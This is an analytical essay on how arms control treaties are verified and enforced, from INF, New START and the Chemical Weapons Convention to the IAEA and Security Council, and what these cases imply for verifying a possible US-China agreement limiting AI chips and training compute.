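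They measure the depth of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty gives each side more to gain by cheating, so it needs a heavier punishment. In their model of two countries cutting tariffs, a 5% cut survives if each expects two periods of retaliation for cheating. A 37% cut requires retaliation that lasts forever, and no threat can sustain a deeper cut. The figures depend on their assumptions and come from trade rather than weapons. The general rule is that punishment must take away at least as much as the cheating state gained, which may be more or less than the harm it did to the other side.

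Arms control before 1987 fits their argument well. The first agreement on offensive missiles froze land-based launchers at roughly the number the two sides already had or were building. SALT II would have let the number of land-based missiles with several warheads grow by 40% by 1985. The Congressional Research Service found that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned nuclear forces much. The Soviets accepted the ABM Treaty willingly, partly because their defensive technology was not good enough yet. Giving up one unfinished radar to preserve that treaty was a fairly small sacrifice.

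An older example, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, supports the same conclusion. Downs and colleagues describe it as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded their 33,000-ton limit by nearly 3,000 tons, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than Japan had announced.

Downs and colleagues have more trouble explaining the INF Treaty and START, because both required deep cuts without any formal system of punishment. They acknowledge this but question how deep the cuts really were, since the Soviet Union, which would otherwise have kept the missiles, soon ceased to exist. This objection is fair for START, which the two sides signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It is weaker for the INF Treaty, signed four years earlier by a Soviet government that still expected to last.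 Still, the INF Treaty worked for as long as both governments preferred it to the alternative. Gorbachev already wanted fewer missiles and better relations with the West when he signed it, and a later Russian government that wanted the missiles back built them.

### What enforcement between superpowers achieved

Enforcement between the two superpowers therefore worked only to a modest extent. Each usually found out about the other's serious breaches, although the biological programme ran for 16 years before anyone outside knew its scale. The violator corrected some breaches, either because they were minor or because it wanted something the other side could withhold. None of the five cases shows one superpower forcing the other to give up a weapon it was determined to keep.

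The last remedy was to leave the treaty. Leaving mainly helps the injured side, which no longer has to observe limits that its rival is ignoring. The United States could use this remedy in 2019 because it had the money and engineers to build what the treaty had banned, and it tested a missile 16 days after withdrawing. A state that could not build the weapon would have gained little by leaving. Even for the United States, leaving had a serious drawback, because the breach had involved one type of missile, and after the withdrawal neither country had to limit any of the missiles the treaty had covered.

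## How multilateral treaties answer a major power's breach

Leaving a treaty is a much weaker threat when the treaty has nearly 200 members. Britain blamed Russia for a 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England. If Britain had left the Chemical Weapons Convention in response, it would have gained the right to make weapons it did not want, and Russia would have lost nothing. Multilateral treaties therefore usually leave the response to institutions. An inspectorate reports a breach, a governing board judges it, and the United Nations Security Council may punish it.

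Critics complain that this procedure works against weak states but not strong ones. This accountability gap is real, but weak states often escape punishment too, especially when a major power protects them.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The IAEA's statute, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, sets out the nuclear version:

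1. Inspectors report a breach to the agency's director general.
2. The director general sends the report to the Board of Governors.
3. If the board agrees that there is a breach, it tells the state to correct it and reports the state to the Security Council, the UN General Assembly and all the agency's members.
4. The Security Council decides whether to do anything.

The board has 35 members and takes most decisions by simple majority. Major powers always have seats, because the statute reserves places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, but they have no veto. When the board reported Iran in September 2026, Russia and China voted against and lost 23 to 3, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

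The board can also report a state without proving that it is making a bomb. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the board can do so if the agency is unable to verify that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. A state therefore cannot escape a report simply by keeping inspectors out.

The board's own penalties are mild. It can stop the agency's assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment, and the agency's members can suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote. These penalties might worry a country that depends on the agency's help, but no major power depends on it. Wasil and colleagues note that only the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force.

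Any permanent member of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France) can veto sanctions on itself. Sanctions need votes in favour from nine of the Council's 15 members and no vote against from a permanent member. The UN Charter requires a country to abstain from some decisions about settling its own disputes peacefully, but not from decisions about sanctions or force. Since 2022, each veto has led to a debate in the General Assembly, which can criticise a country but cannot order sanctions.

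The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure. Members of the OPCW, the body that implements it, can suspend a violator's rights, recommend joint measures, or take the gravest cases to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

Carlson lists six states that the IAEA's board had found in non-compliance by 2022. None was a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

| State | Year | What the Security Council did |
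|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Condemned the breach; it was already disarming Iraq after the Gulf War |
| Romania | 1992 | Nothing; a new government had disclosed its predecessor's experiment |
| North Korea | 1993 | Asked it to reconsider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty; no sanctions until 2006 |
| Libya | 2004 | Welcomed its decision to give up its weapons programmes |
| Iran | 2006 | Imposed sanctions within the year |
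| Syria | 2011 | Nothing; Russia and China had voted against the report |

Only Iraq and Iran came under heavy pressure from the UN Security Council soon after being found in noncompliance, and Iraq had just lost a war. Romania and Libya had already changed course, so there was little to punish. Enforcement failed with North Korea and Syria, both much weaker than any permanent member of the council.

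### Rules that spare the nuclear powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty treats states unequally even before any breach, because the duty to accept safeguards does not apply to the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. These five, which are also the Security Council's permanent members, have instead offered voluntarily to accept safeguards. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *IAEA safeguards*, Britain, for example, offers material and facilities in its civilian nuclear industry, and the IAEA selects from them.

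The IAEA selects very few eligible facilities for inspection. The *Hiroshima Report* (2014) says that the United States had made more than 290 facilities eligible, but an IAEA list for the end of 2012 included only one American storage facility, one Russian storage facility and three facilities in China. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* adds that the agency does not publish how many inspections it conducts in the five countries.

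More inspections there would reveal little about compliance. The United States never promised to forgo nuclear weapons, so moving plutonium from a civilian store to a weapons plant would not break such a promise. The IAEA (2024) could conclude only that the owners of material in the selected facilities had either kept it in peaceful use or withdrawn it as their agreements allowed. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the offers were meant to reassure other countries that safeguards would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

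The five states' main duty in return is to disarm, and nobody verifies it. Article VI of the treaty requires every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or warhead limit, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, tried to enforce the duty in court. In 2014 it brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so the cases against the others, including the United States, Russia and China, did not proceed. In 2016 the court dismissed the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the islands sued. The judges split 8–8 on the British case, and the president's casting vote decided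 it.

The yearbook of the UN disarmament office, UNODA, describes growing frustration among states without nuclear weapons at a 2024 treaty meeting. They object to what the treaty demands of the five nuclear-weapon states, not to how it is enforced. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better test of enforcement because it bans the same weapons for all its members.

### Russia and the chemical ban

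The UK Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026) accuses Russia of three poisonings. It says that Russia used Novichok, a group of Soviet-developed nerve agents, in Salisbury in 2018, which led to a British woman's death. It says Russia used Novichok again in 2020, against the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. It also says that Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. Russia denies all three accusations.

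After the Salisbury attack, more than 20 countries expelled over 100 Russian diplomats. In 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, and Russia agreed to the change. In 2021, 45 members used the convention's clarification procedure to question Russia about the first attack on Navalny. Russia replied mostly with questions of its own. None of these governments requested a challenge inspection, which would have required them to say where in Russia to look.

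Russia answered the epibatidine accusation by disputing which treaty applied. Its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said that toxins came under the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Russian news site The Insider. This legal argument is weak, because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin, and its strictest list includes ricin, a toxin from castor beans. But the biological treaty would suit Russia better, because it has no inspectorate and its members take complaints to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

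Russia had tried that procedure itself in 2022, when it asked the council to investigate American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined it in voting for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and ten members abstained. Even if the proposal had won enough votes to pass, the United States could have vetoed it.

The five European governments also suspect that Russia kept some of its chemical weapons. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, but this could not rule out an undeclared one. Inspectors faced the same problem with secret nuclear sites.

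Inspectors may also lack the mandate to identify who broke a treaty, as with Russia's alleged use of tear gas in Ukraine. The convention lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. The OPCW (2025) found the tear gas CS in soil and plants where grenades had landed near the front. Its staff could not say who had used the grenades because their mandate was only to establish whether they came from the front line, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

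*Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that an official investigation first connected the gas to Russian forces in November 2026. Ukraine ran the investigation with the OPCW's help and focused on one attack in September 2024. Investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows a drone dropping a gas grenade on Ukrainian troops. OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed CS tear gas in samples from the scene, but the attribution to Russian forces comes from Ukraine's investigation. Russia has denied using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

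The investigation took more than two years to attribute one of the roughly 14,000 similar incidents that Ukraine alleges. A week after the report appeared, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW's procedures to identify those responsible (The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*).

### A lost seat

Russia has faced some consequences inside the OPCW. In 2023 it lost its place on the 41-member Executive Council, receiving 65 of the 66 votes it needed. It failed to regain a seat in each of the next three years. In November 2026, Poland received 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*.

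Tarabrin complained that countries with shared military interests now hold more than a third of the council's seats (TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*). He has a point that elections are political, since members choose representatives for many reasons. Losing a vote is not a legal finding that Russia broke the convention.

Formally suspending Russia's rights would take a two-thirds majority of members voting for or against. Judging by the election, the vote would be close. Each member could vote for two candidates, so if all of them used both votes, the 274 votes came from 137 members. If Russia's 46 supporters all opposed suspension and the other 91 members supported it, the motion would get 66.4%, just short of two-thirds. It would pass if a few of Russia's supporters abstained, but some of the countries that voted for Poland and Estonia might also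 hesitate to suspend a major power.

In three years off the council, Russia has not visibly changed its behaviour. In March 2026 Ukraine told the council that it had recorded more than 12,500 incidents involving hazardous chemical munitions, and by November its count had passed 14,000. Both figures come from Ukraine, which is a party to the war.

Individual governments have added penalties. The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* recounts that the United States sanctioned Russian government bodies and companies in 2024 after concluding that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned two Russian research staff over the poison it says killed Navalny (The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*). But both governments had already imposed much heavier sanctions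 over the invasion of Ukraine. Russia lost little from a further breach because they had few strong economic penalties left to add.

### The American delay

The United States missed a deadline under the same convention to destroy its chemical weapons. The deadline was 2007, with a possible extension to April 2012, but the United States finished in July 2023. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. In 2011 the members voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let countries that were going to miss the 2012 deadline continue under extra reporting rules, without declaring any of them in breach.

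The decision also covered Libya, which weakens the view that it was special treatment for major powers. The American delay came largely from cost, safety requirements and local opposition to burning the weapons, and OPCW inspectors watched the destruction, so the members had good reason to believe the United States intended to finish. It is less clear whether they would have been as patient with a government that most of them distrusted, so the case is only weak evidence of an accountability gap.

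### Iraq and Syria

Iraq faced much tougher enforcement. After a coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and kept broad economic sanctions in place. UN inspectors had a legal right to go almost anywhere. Backed by the threat of air strikes, they oversaw the destruction of most of Iraq's chemical weapons and dismantled its nuclear programme.

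The inspections in Iraq depended on unusual conditions: Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war, and no permanent member of the Security Council would protect it. By the later 1990s, Russia, China and France wanted to ease the sanctions. In December 1998 the inspectors left shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. In March 2003 France and Russia threatened to veto a resolution authorising war, and the United States and Britain stopped seeking the resolution and invaded without it.

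The veto therefore kept the council from approving the invasion but did not protect Iraq. Iraq's case is good evidence that weak states can suffer far harsher punishment than strong ones. It does little to show that multilateral enforcement identifies the right violators, because the harshest penalty came after Iraq had disarmed, from two countries acting without the council.

Syria had a more useful protector in Russia. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Under a US-Russian deal, President Bashar al-Assad joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Security Council unanimously supported the deal and said it would impose measures if Syria broke the terms. But imposing them required a new vote, which Russia could veto.

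Chemical attacks continued, and in 2015 the council set up a joint UN-OPCW team to find out who was responsible. The team blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. In October and November, Russia blocked three attempts to extend the team's mandate, so its work ended.

The OPCW's members then got around the veto by voting 82 to 24, in June 2018, to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The staff blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in 2017, and in 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office.

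This restored the power to name a culprit but not to impose serious penalties. Russian aircraft were helping to keep Assad in power, which mattered far more to him than a vote in The Hague. Inspectors were able to visit suspected sites that he had never declared only after he fell in December 2024 and a new Syrian government let them in. Inside the OPCW, Syria's punishment was a little more formal than Russia's, but neither was severe.

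### A veto against the monitors

In March 2024 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. The panel had existed since 2009 and reported on smuggling, weapons sales and other breaches. Thirteen council members voted to extend its mandate and China abstained. The panel had been examining evidence that Russia was itself breaching the sanctions by buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

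Russia could end the monitoring by vetoing the panel's regular renewal, but it could not end the sanctions, which continue until the council votes to lift them. The United States, Britain or France could veto that. A veto blocks new decisions and so preserves whatever happens without one. This favoured Russia in Syria and North Korea, because the mandates of both monitoring teams expired unless the council renewed them.

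Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team later in 2024. The team can publish evidence but lacks the UN panel's mandate, and Russia and North Korea can dismiss its findings as the work of opponents.

### What the treaty data measure

The Uppsala research sprint produced two sets of figures that seem to support bilateral treaties. The first is from *Who Watches?*, in which Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that the parties themselves did the inspecting in 58 of 61 bilateral verification mechanisms, or 95%, a figure Andersson Sundén and colleagues also report. Because this is a count of mechanisms rather than treaties, a treaty with many kinds of inspection counts several times.

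In multilateral treaties, the parties' own inspectors still handled 53% of mechanisms, so the contrast is smaller than one might infer from the 95%. A body set up by the treaty handled 26%, and an existing outside organisation handled 21%. International bodies were responsible for nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, though the figures do not cover whether anyone used them.

The other set is the verification scores out of 100 that Miars and colleagues gave the treaties:

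| Agreement | Parties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | Originally two | 58.69 |
| New START | Two | 56.84 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | Several | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | Many | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly all states | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Many | 17.35 |

Miars and colleagues attribute the high scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both superpowers wanted strict verification and could demand it. This fits the START treaties but not the Iran deal, under which only Iran accepted inspections. Sanctions and the promise of relief from them better explain the Iran deal's score.

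The Antarctic Treaty's low score also looks odd. The treaty bans military activity in Antarctica and lets observers from its leading members enter any station at any time. Americans have used this right to inspect Soviet and Russian stations. The treaty scores badly because it is short and has one very broad inspection right, while Miars and colleagues give high weights to the number of mechanisms and the phases of a weapon's life that they cover.

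Neither set of figures measures enforcement. New START has the second-highest score, yet Russia refused inspections for more than three years before the treaty expired. The figures support the narrower claim that states have written more detailed verification into agreements between two rivals than into most multilateral agreements.

### Mutual inspection among many states

Major powers accept international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a normal year, the OPCW inspects around 240 industrial sites, including some in the United States, Russia and China. The United States has added conditions, such as a law that forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. But its factories face the same basic inspection rules as those in much weaker states, whereas it can choose which nuclear sites to offer for inspection.

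Many countries can also inspect each other directly. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in 1990, limited NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks each and also capped their artillery, armoured vehicles, aircraft and attack helicopters. The members exchanged data, inspected each other's bases and destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. Because the members at first belonged to two roughly equal blocs, the treaty worked somewhat like a bilateral one.

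Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in December 2007. It complained that NATO countries had not ratified an updated version of the treaty, and they objected that Russian troops were still in Georgia and Moldova. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped giving Russia their data but kept sharing it with the other members. They were thus able to retaliate against one member of a multilateral treaty while still cooperating with the rest. Russia did not resume its participation, and it formally withdrew in 2023.

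The Open Skies Treaty worked similarly. Its members, eventually 34, flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory and shared the pictures. Each had to accept a quota of flights. Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and kept aircraft away from part of its border with Georgia. The United States responded by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii and withdrawing permission for some overnight stops.

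This response matched the breach well because it restricted the same kind of access and was easy to reverse, but it did not settle the dispute. The United States left in November 2020. Russia could still fly over Germany and France, but not over its main rival. It asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures to Washington, then left the next year. The treaty remained in force among more than 30 countries, which a bilateral treaty could not have done.

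### Numbers or the power to retaliate

If the number of parties were what mattered most, bilateral treaties should do clearly better. The record is less tidy.

| Breach or dispute | Parties to the treaty | Could others respond in kind? | Main response | Did it restore compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 2 | Yes | Refusal to conclude START | Yes |
| Russia's INF missile | Mainly 2 | Yes | American withdrawal | No |
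| European forces | 30 | Partly | Allies withheld data from Russia | No |
| Open Skies | 34 | Yes | Limits on Russian flights, then withdrawal | No |
| Russia and chemical weapons | 193 | Not legally | Lost council seat, national sanctions | No sign of it |
| Syria and chemical weapons | About 190 | Not legally | Suspended voting rights | Not under Assad |

Countries' ability to retaliate in kind explains how they respond to a breach better than the number of parties to the treaty does. Countries that could withhold the same access or build the same weapon did so under both bilateral and multilateral treaties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, retaliation in kind would be illegal, and most governments would not want chemical weapons anyway, so they turned to votes and sanctions.

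But neither explanation predicts that pressure will work. It worked in only one case in the table, Krasnoyarsk, where the Soviet Union wanted a new treaty more than an unfinished radar. Six cases are also too few to separate the effect of the number of parties from the effects of other differences between the treaties. Most bilateral arms treaties have been between two nuclear superpowers, while the largest multilateral ones ban weapons that most members never had.

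The number of parties still affects who is willing to enforce a treaty. Suppose that correcting a breach is worth 100 to the injured states in total, and that imposing effective sanctions would cost a country 10. In a two-party treaty, the injured state gets the whole benefit and has good reason to act. If 192 members share the benefit equally, each gets about 0.5, so none has a reason to act alone. In practice the harm is uneven, which helps explain why Britain and Ukraine pressed their complaints against Russia much harder than most members did.

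A large group can also impose penalties that no single member could, as it did with the sanctions on Iraq and Iran. Those countries could not retaliate as strongly, and for a time no permanent member of the Security Council was willing to block the penalties. Syria was no stronger than Iraq, but it had Russia's support. Russia has its own veto, nuclear weapons and large energy exports, so punishing it is expensive and dangerous even for governments that agree about the breach. Admitting fewer countries to a treaty would remove some of the problems of organising a response, but Russia would still be just as hard to punish.

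## Whether an AI agreement would meet the same limits

The United States and China would both be at least as hard to punish as Russia, so an AI agreement between them would depend mostly on how each could respond to a breach by the other. American and Soviet leaders could respond fairly well because their arsenals were roughly equal, a little cheating endangered neither side, and new weapons took years to build, but countries competing in AI may have none of these advantages.

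### Comparable strength

The superpowers agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in launchers. Agreement depended on each side being able to build what the other refused to give up. The two sides did not need exact equality, since the INF Treaty required the Soviets to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans.

The United States believes it leads in AI and wants to keep that lead. After the September 2026 summit, Trump put the lead at one to two years and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, Bessent called the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

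Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) that limits would be easiest to agree before any country gets far ahead. After that, it is hard to find anything valuable enough to offer the leader in return for accepting them. A shared limit would let the country behind catch up, while freezing each country at its current level would give the one behind little reason to sign.

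China already makes the weaker side's argument about nuclear weapons. Mint reports estimates of around 620 Chinese warheads and about 5,000 American ones, and Beijing says this gap is why it will not negotiate on the same terms as Washington and Moscow. It could make the same argument about a gap in AI chips.

Daley argues in War on the Rocks that even an agreement only to declare large training runs requires both sides to expect AI development to continue, and to believe they would lose more from an emergency effort to catch up than they could gain by hiding a run.

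### How much cheating each side could tolerate

Under New START, 50 hidden warheads would have added about 3% to a side's limit of 1,550, and the other side could still have retaliated from its submarines. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that once both countries could strike back after a surprise attack, an extra warhead was worth little, which made it easier to agree on limits. But hidden warheads matter more when the limit is lower. Under a total ban on nuclear weapons, a country that hid 50 warheads would have a monopoly if the others complied.

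Limits on training compute work the same way. At the speed used earlier, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100 chips performs about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a year.

| Limit on a training run | Hidden cluster's yearly output compared with the limit |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 13% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 1.3 times |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 13 times |

The parties could ignore this cluster under the loosest limit but not under the strictest. If they started at 10<sup>27</sup> and lowered the limit ninefold over two years to offset better algorithms, the cluster's output would rise from 13% of the limit to about 115%. Under an agreement meant to hold capability constant, the parties could therefore tolerate less cheating every year.

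How much this matters depends on how much advantage a slightly better model gives. Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that the incentive to break an agreement would grow as AI became more decisive in war. That would be the opposite of the nuclear case, where extra warheads lost value. Nobody knows whether he is right, but governments may plan as if he is. Panda and McKeon note that the higher the stakes, the harder it is for a government to dismiss the worst case. For example, American planners never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike.

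Both governments already talk about AI in these terms. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes Trump saying "whoever wins AI wins" and describes AI as central to China's latest five-year plan.

### A response that arrives too late

Suppose a forbidden training run gives its owner a useful advantage after 60 days. The other side detects the run after 30 days, and its response takes another 90 days to have any effect, so it works only on day 120, 60 days too late. Even if inspectors had detected the run on its first day, the response would still have been 30 days late. Better inspections alone cannot solve this problem, so the parties would also have to respond faster or make a breach take longer to produce an advantage.

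Washington had far more time with the Krasnoyarsk radar, at least three years between discovering it and the earliest date it could have started operating.

The 90 days in the example could be the time the injured country needs to respond in kind. It would spend 30 days taking chips off other work and 60 doing a similar run, which would leave the cheating country 60 days ahead. But if the injured country had only a third as many chips, its run would take 180 days, and the cheating country would be 180 days ahead. A weaker country therefore also responds more slowly, even if its inspectors are just as good.

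One way to slow a breach is to limit how many chips a country can use without monitoring. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days, so leaving 120 days for detection and response means keeping every unmonitored cluster below about 24,000 H100s. If training became three times as efficient each year, the figure would fall to about 8,000 after one year and under 3,000 after two. (This assumes that nobody combines several clusters. It also ignores the time needed to put a finished model to use, which would give the injured side longer.)

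Emery-Xu and colleagues raise a more basic problem with reciprocity. A threat to retaliate works only if the injured side can still carry it out, and they think a single breach of an AI agreement might leave it unable to. They therefore want negotiators to consider where each major power would stand if the agreement collapsed. Being able to keep its chips and restart training quickly would make a country safer, but it would also help a country that planned to cheat.

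### Whether a lead in AI would last

This danger looks smaller if rivals catch up quickly. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years before the Soviets built their own, which President Truman had insisted they would "never" do. The highest figure Trump gave for the American lead in AI is two years, half as long as that monopoly.

The gap in models has sometimes been much shorter. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and R1 roughly matched o1's performance. That comparison is old and relies partly on DeepSeek's own tests. Trump's estimate is more recent, but he has political reasons to claim a large lead.

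The gap in chips may be wider. Bessent said China was buying few of the H200 chips available to it under licence because it was developing its own, and was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne). Trump has acknowledged that China will make its own chips if the United States refuses to sell them, according to KJZZ. China could therefore match an American model soon after its release but be unable to run as many copies of it.

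A short lead could still become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the United States is one year ahead and builds a system that doubles its pace of research. By the time China has a similar system a year later, the United States has made two years of progress at the old pace. China is still one year behind on the calendar, but the gap in capability has doubled. This could happen even though rivals have so far caught up within a year or two.

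Nuclear weapons limit what either country could do with such a lead. A better model would not protect the United States from Chinese missiles unless it could help find and destroy them or disable the systems that command them. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a RAND workshop that suggested AI might undermine nuclear stability even between these two countries. Without such a capability, a lead could still bring large economic and intelligence advantages, but it would not leave the other side helpless. This outcome seems more likely on current evidence, though neither government can be sure enough of it to ignore a breach.

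### China's limited record

China has never been party to a bilateral treaty on verifying nuclear weapons, so there is no record of how it would behave under one. It has accepted other kinds of inspection. The OPCW inspects its chemical plants, and the IAEA has selected a few of its civilian nuclear facilities to inspect. In 1997 China signed an agreement with Russia and three Central Asian states that limited forces near their borders and provided for mutual inspections. None of these arrangements gave Americans access to China's nuclear forces. Beijing has long seen secrecy about them as protection for its smaller arsenal.

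Nuclear contacts between China and the United States have been fragile. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on methods of accounting for nuclear material, but this ended after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. In July 2024, China suspended arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

More recently, the United States and China have discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported on 6 October that the Trump administration was pressing for the visits. According to Mint, the Chinese side had raised the idea first, earlier in the year. The talks were informal and mostly took place around meetings of the five recognised nuclear powers. They covered American national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts,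 and Washington was also willing to discuss test sites.

These visits would not require either country to disclose how many warheads it has, and they would be less demanding than the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Still, China's willingness to raise the idea is some evidence against the view that it will never open such places to Americans.

Perry World House doubts, in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), that governments can rebuild the superpowers' treaty system in a world of three nuclear "peers". AI has only two clear leaders, which makes bargaining simpler. Perry World House also thinks agreements on AI in nuclear forces may have better prospects than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing have already agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither can check whether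 the other keeps to this.

The United States may be at least as reluctant as China to accept an AI agreement. The Straits Times reports that Beijing includes AI in its arms control framework, while Washington worries that restraint would slow its progress.

Panda and McKeon propose an expert verification exchange. They want the technical work to begin now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, because a diplomatic agreement and lasting institutions will require more than good technology. They think people with nuclear experience can help with this, and that the nuclear and AI communities should talk more.

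The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants recently proposed red lines around nuclear command systems and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both governments would mean the same level of autonomy when they used the term. These subjects are useful, but they do not settle how to count chips or recognise a training run. In a more practical exchange, engineers from both countries could try to detect a forbidden run on a test cluster that contains no secrets. A successful exercise would not create the political will for a treaty, but it could make it harder for opponents to claim that verification is impossible.

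### Giving up a weapon without a substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues make a broader argument against expecting the major powers to accept limits. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and they think three apparent exceptions fit this pattern:

- The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that could harm the side using them and added little to a nuclear arsenal. British analysts thought their extra deterrent effect was "negligible". The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it.
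- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there. It also restricted deployment and not development.
- The ABM Treaty limited missile defences that did not yet work well enough to change the balance. The United States left in 2002, once the technology looked more promising.

Emery-Xu and colleagues list arms treaties since 1868 and find no precedent for verified limits that would constrain major powers. The list warrants some caution because it gives national technical means as the only verification for START I and New START, although both treaties had extensive on-site inspections.

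The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is probably the best counterexample. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power, yet Britain, the United States and Japan scrapped many of them and mostly stopped building new ones for ten years. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the other two. But the powers could still build cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers, and Japan left the system in the 1930s. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe also limited tanks and artillery, which no army could easily replace. Its members could still keep thousands of them.

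The INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention are weaker counterexamples, because the superpowers had other missiles and other ways to fight. But a country with a large arsenal nearly always has some substitute for any one weapon, so it is hard to say what would count as an exception to the argument.

The naval and conventional treaties show that major powers will accept limits on the number of important weapons they own. A limit on chips would be similar. A limit on training compute would be closer to a restriction on development, because it affects how capable the next model can be. History therefore suggests that major powers are more likely to accept a limit on chips than one on training compute.

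A limit on AI training is also easier to accept because a country can partly make up for it by using more compute at inference time. Nuclear weapons could still protect the country from conquest, although they could not replace AI in cyber operations, intelligence or the economy.

### Keeping an agreement at home

A government that accepts a limit also needs support at home to keep it. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, examines why states sign arms control agreements without ratifying them. It uses the Uppsala database of 128 agreements to test whether the gap between signing and ratification could be predicted by the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, or whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. If anything,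 agreements with more verification had a slightly smaller gap.

This is weak evidence against the fear that strict inspections would make an AI agreement impossible to ratify. The analysis came from a two-day sprint, and it covers only agreements that governments had already reached, so negotiators may have dropped the inspections that their legislatures would have rejected. The number of mechanisms is also a poor measure of how intrusive each one is.

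Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer domestic politics as the explanation, relying on earlier research and individual cases. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. In China, ratification depends more on strategy and on bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. The Iran nuclear deal did not need the Senate's approval because it was a political agreement, which also made it easier for Trump to leave.

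Delay would be especially damaging to an AI treaty. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty waited 16 years for ratification, but its limit on explosive yield was as strict at the end as at the start. A limit on compute would loosen as AI training became more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain used earlier, it would be nine times too loose after two years.

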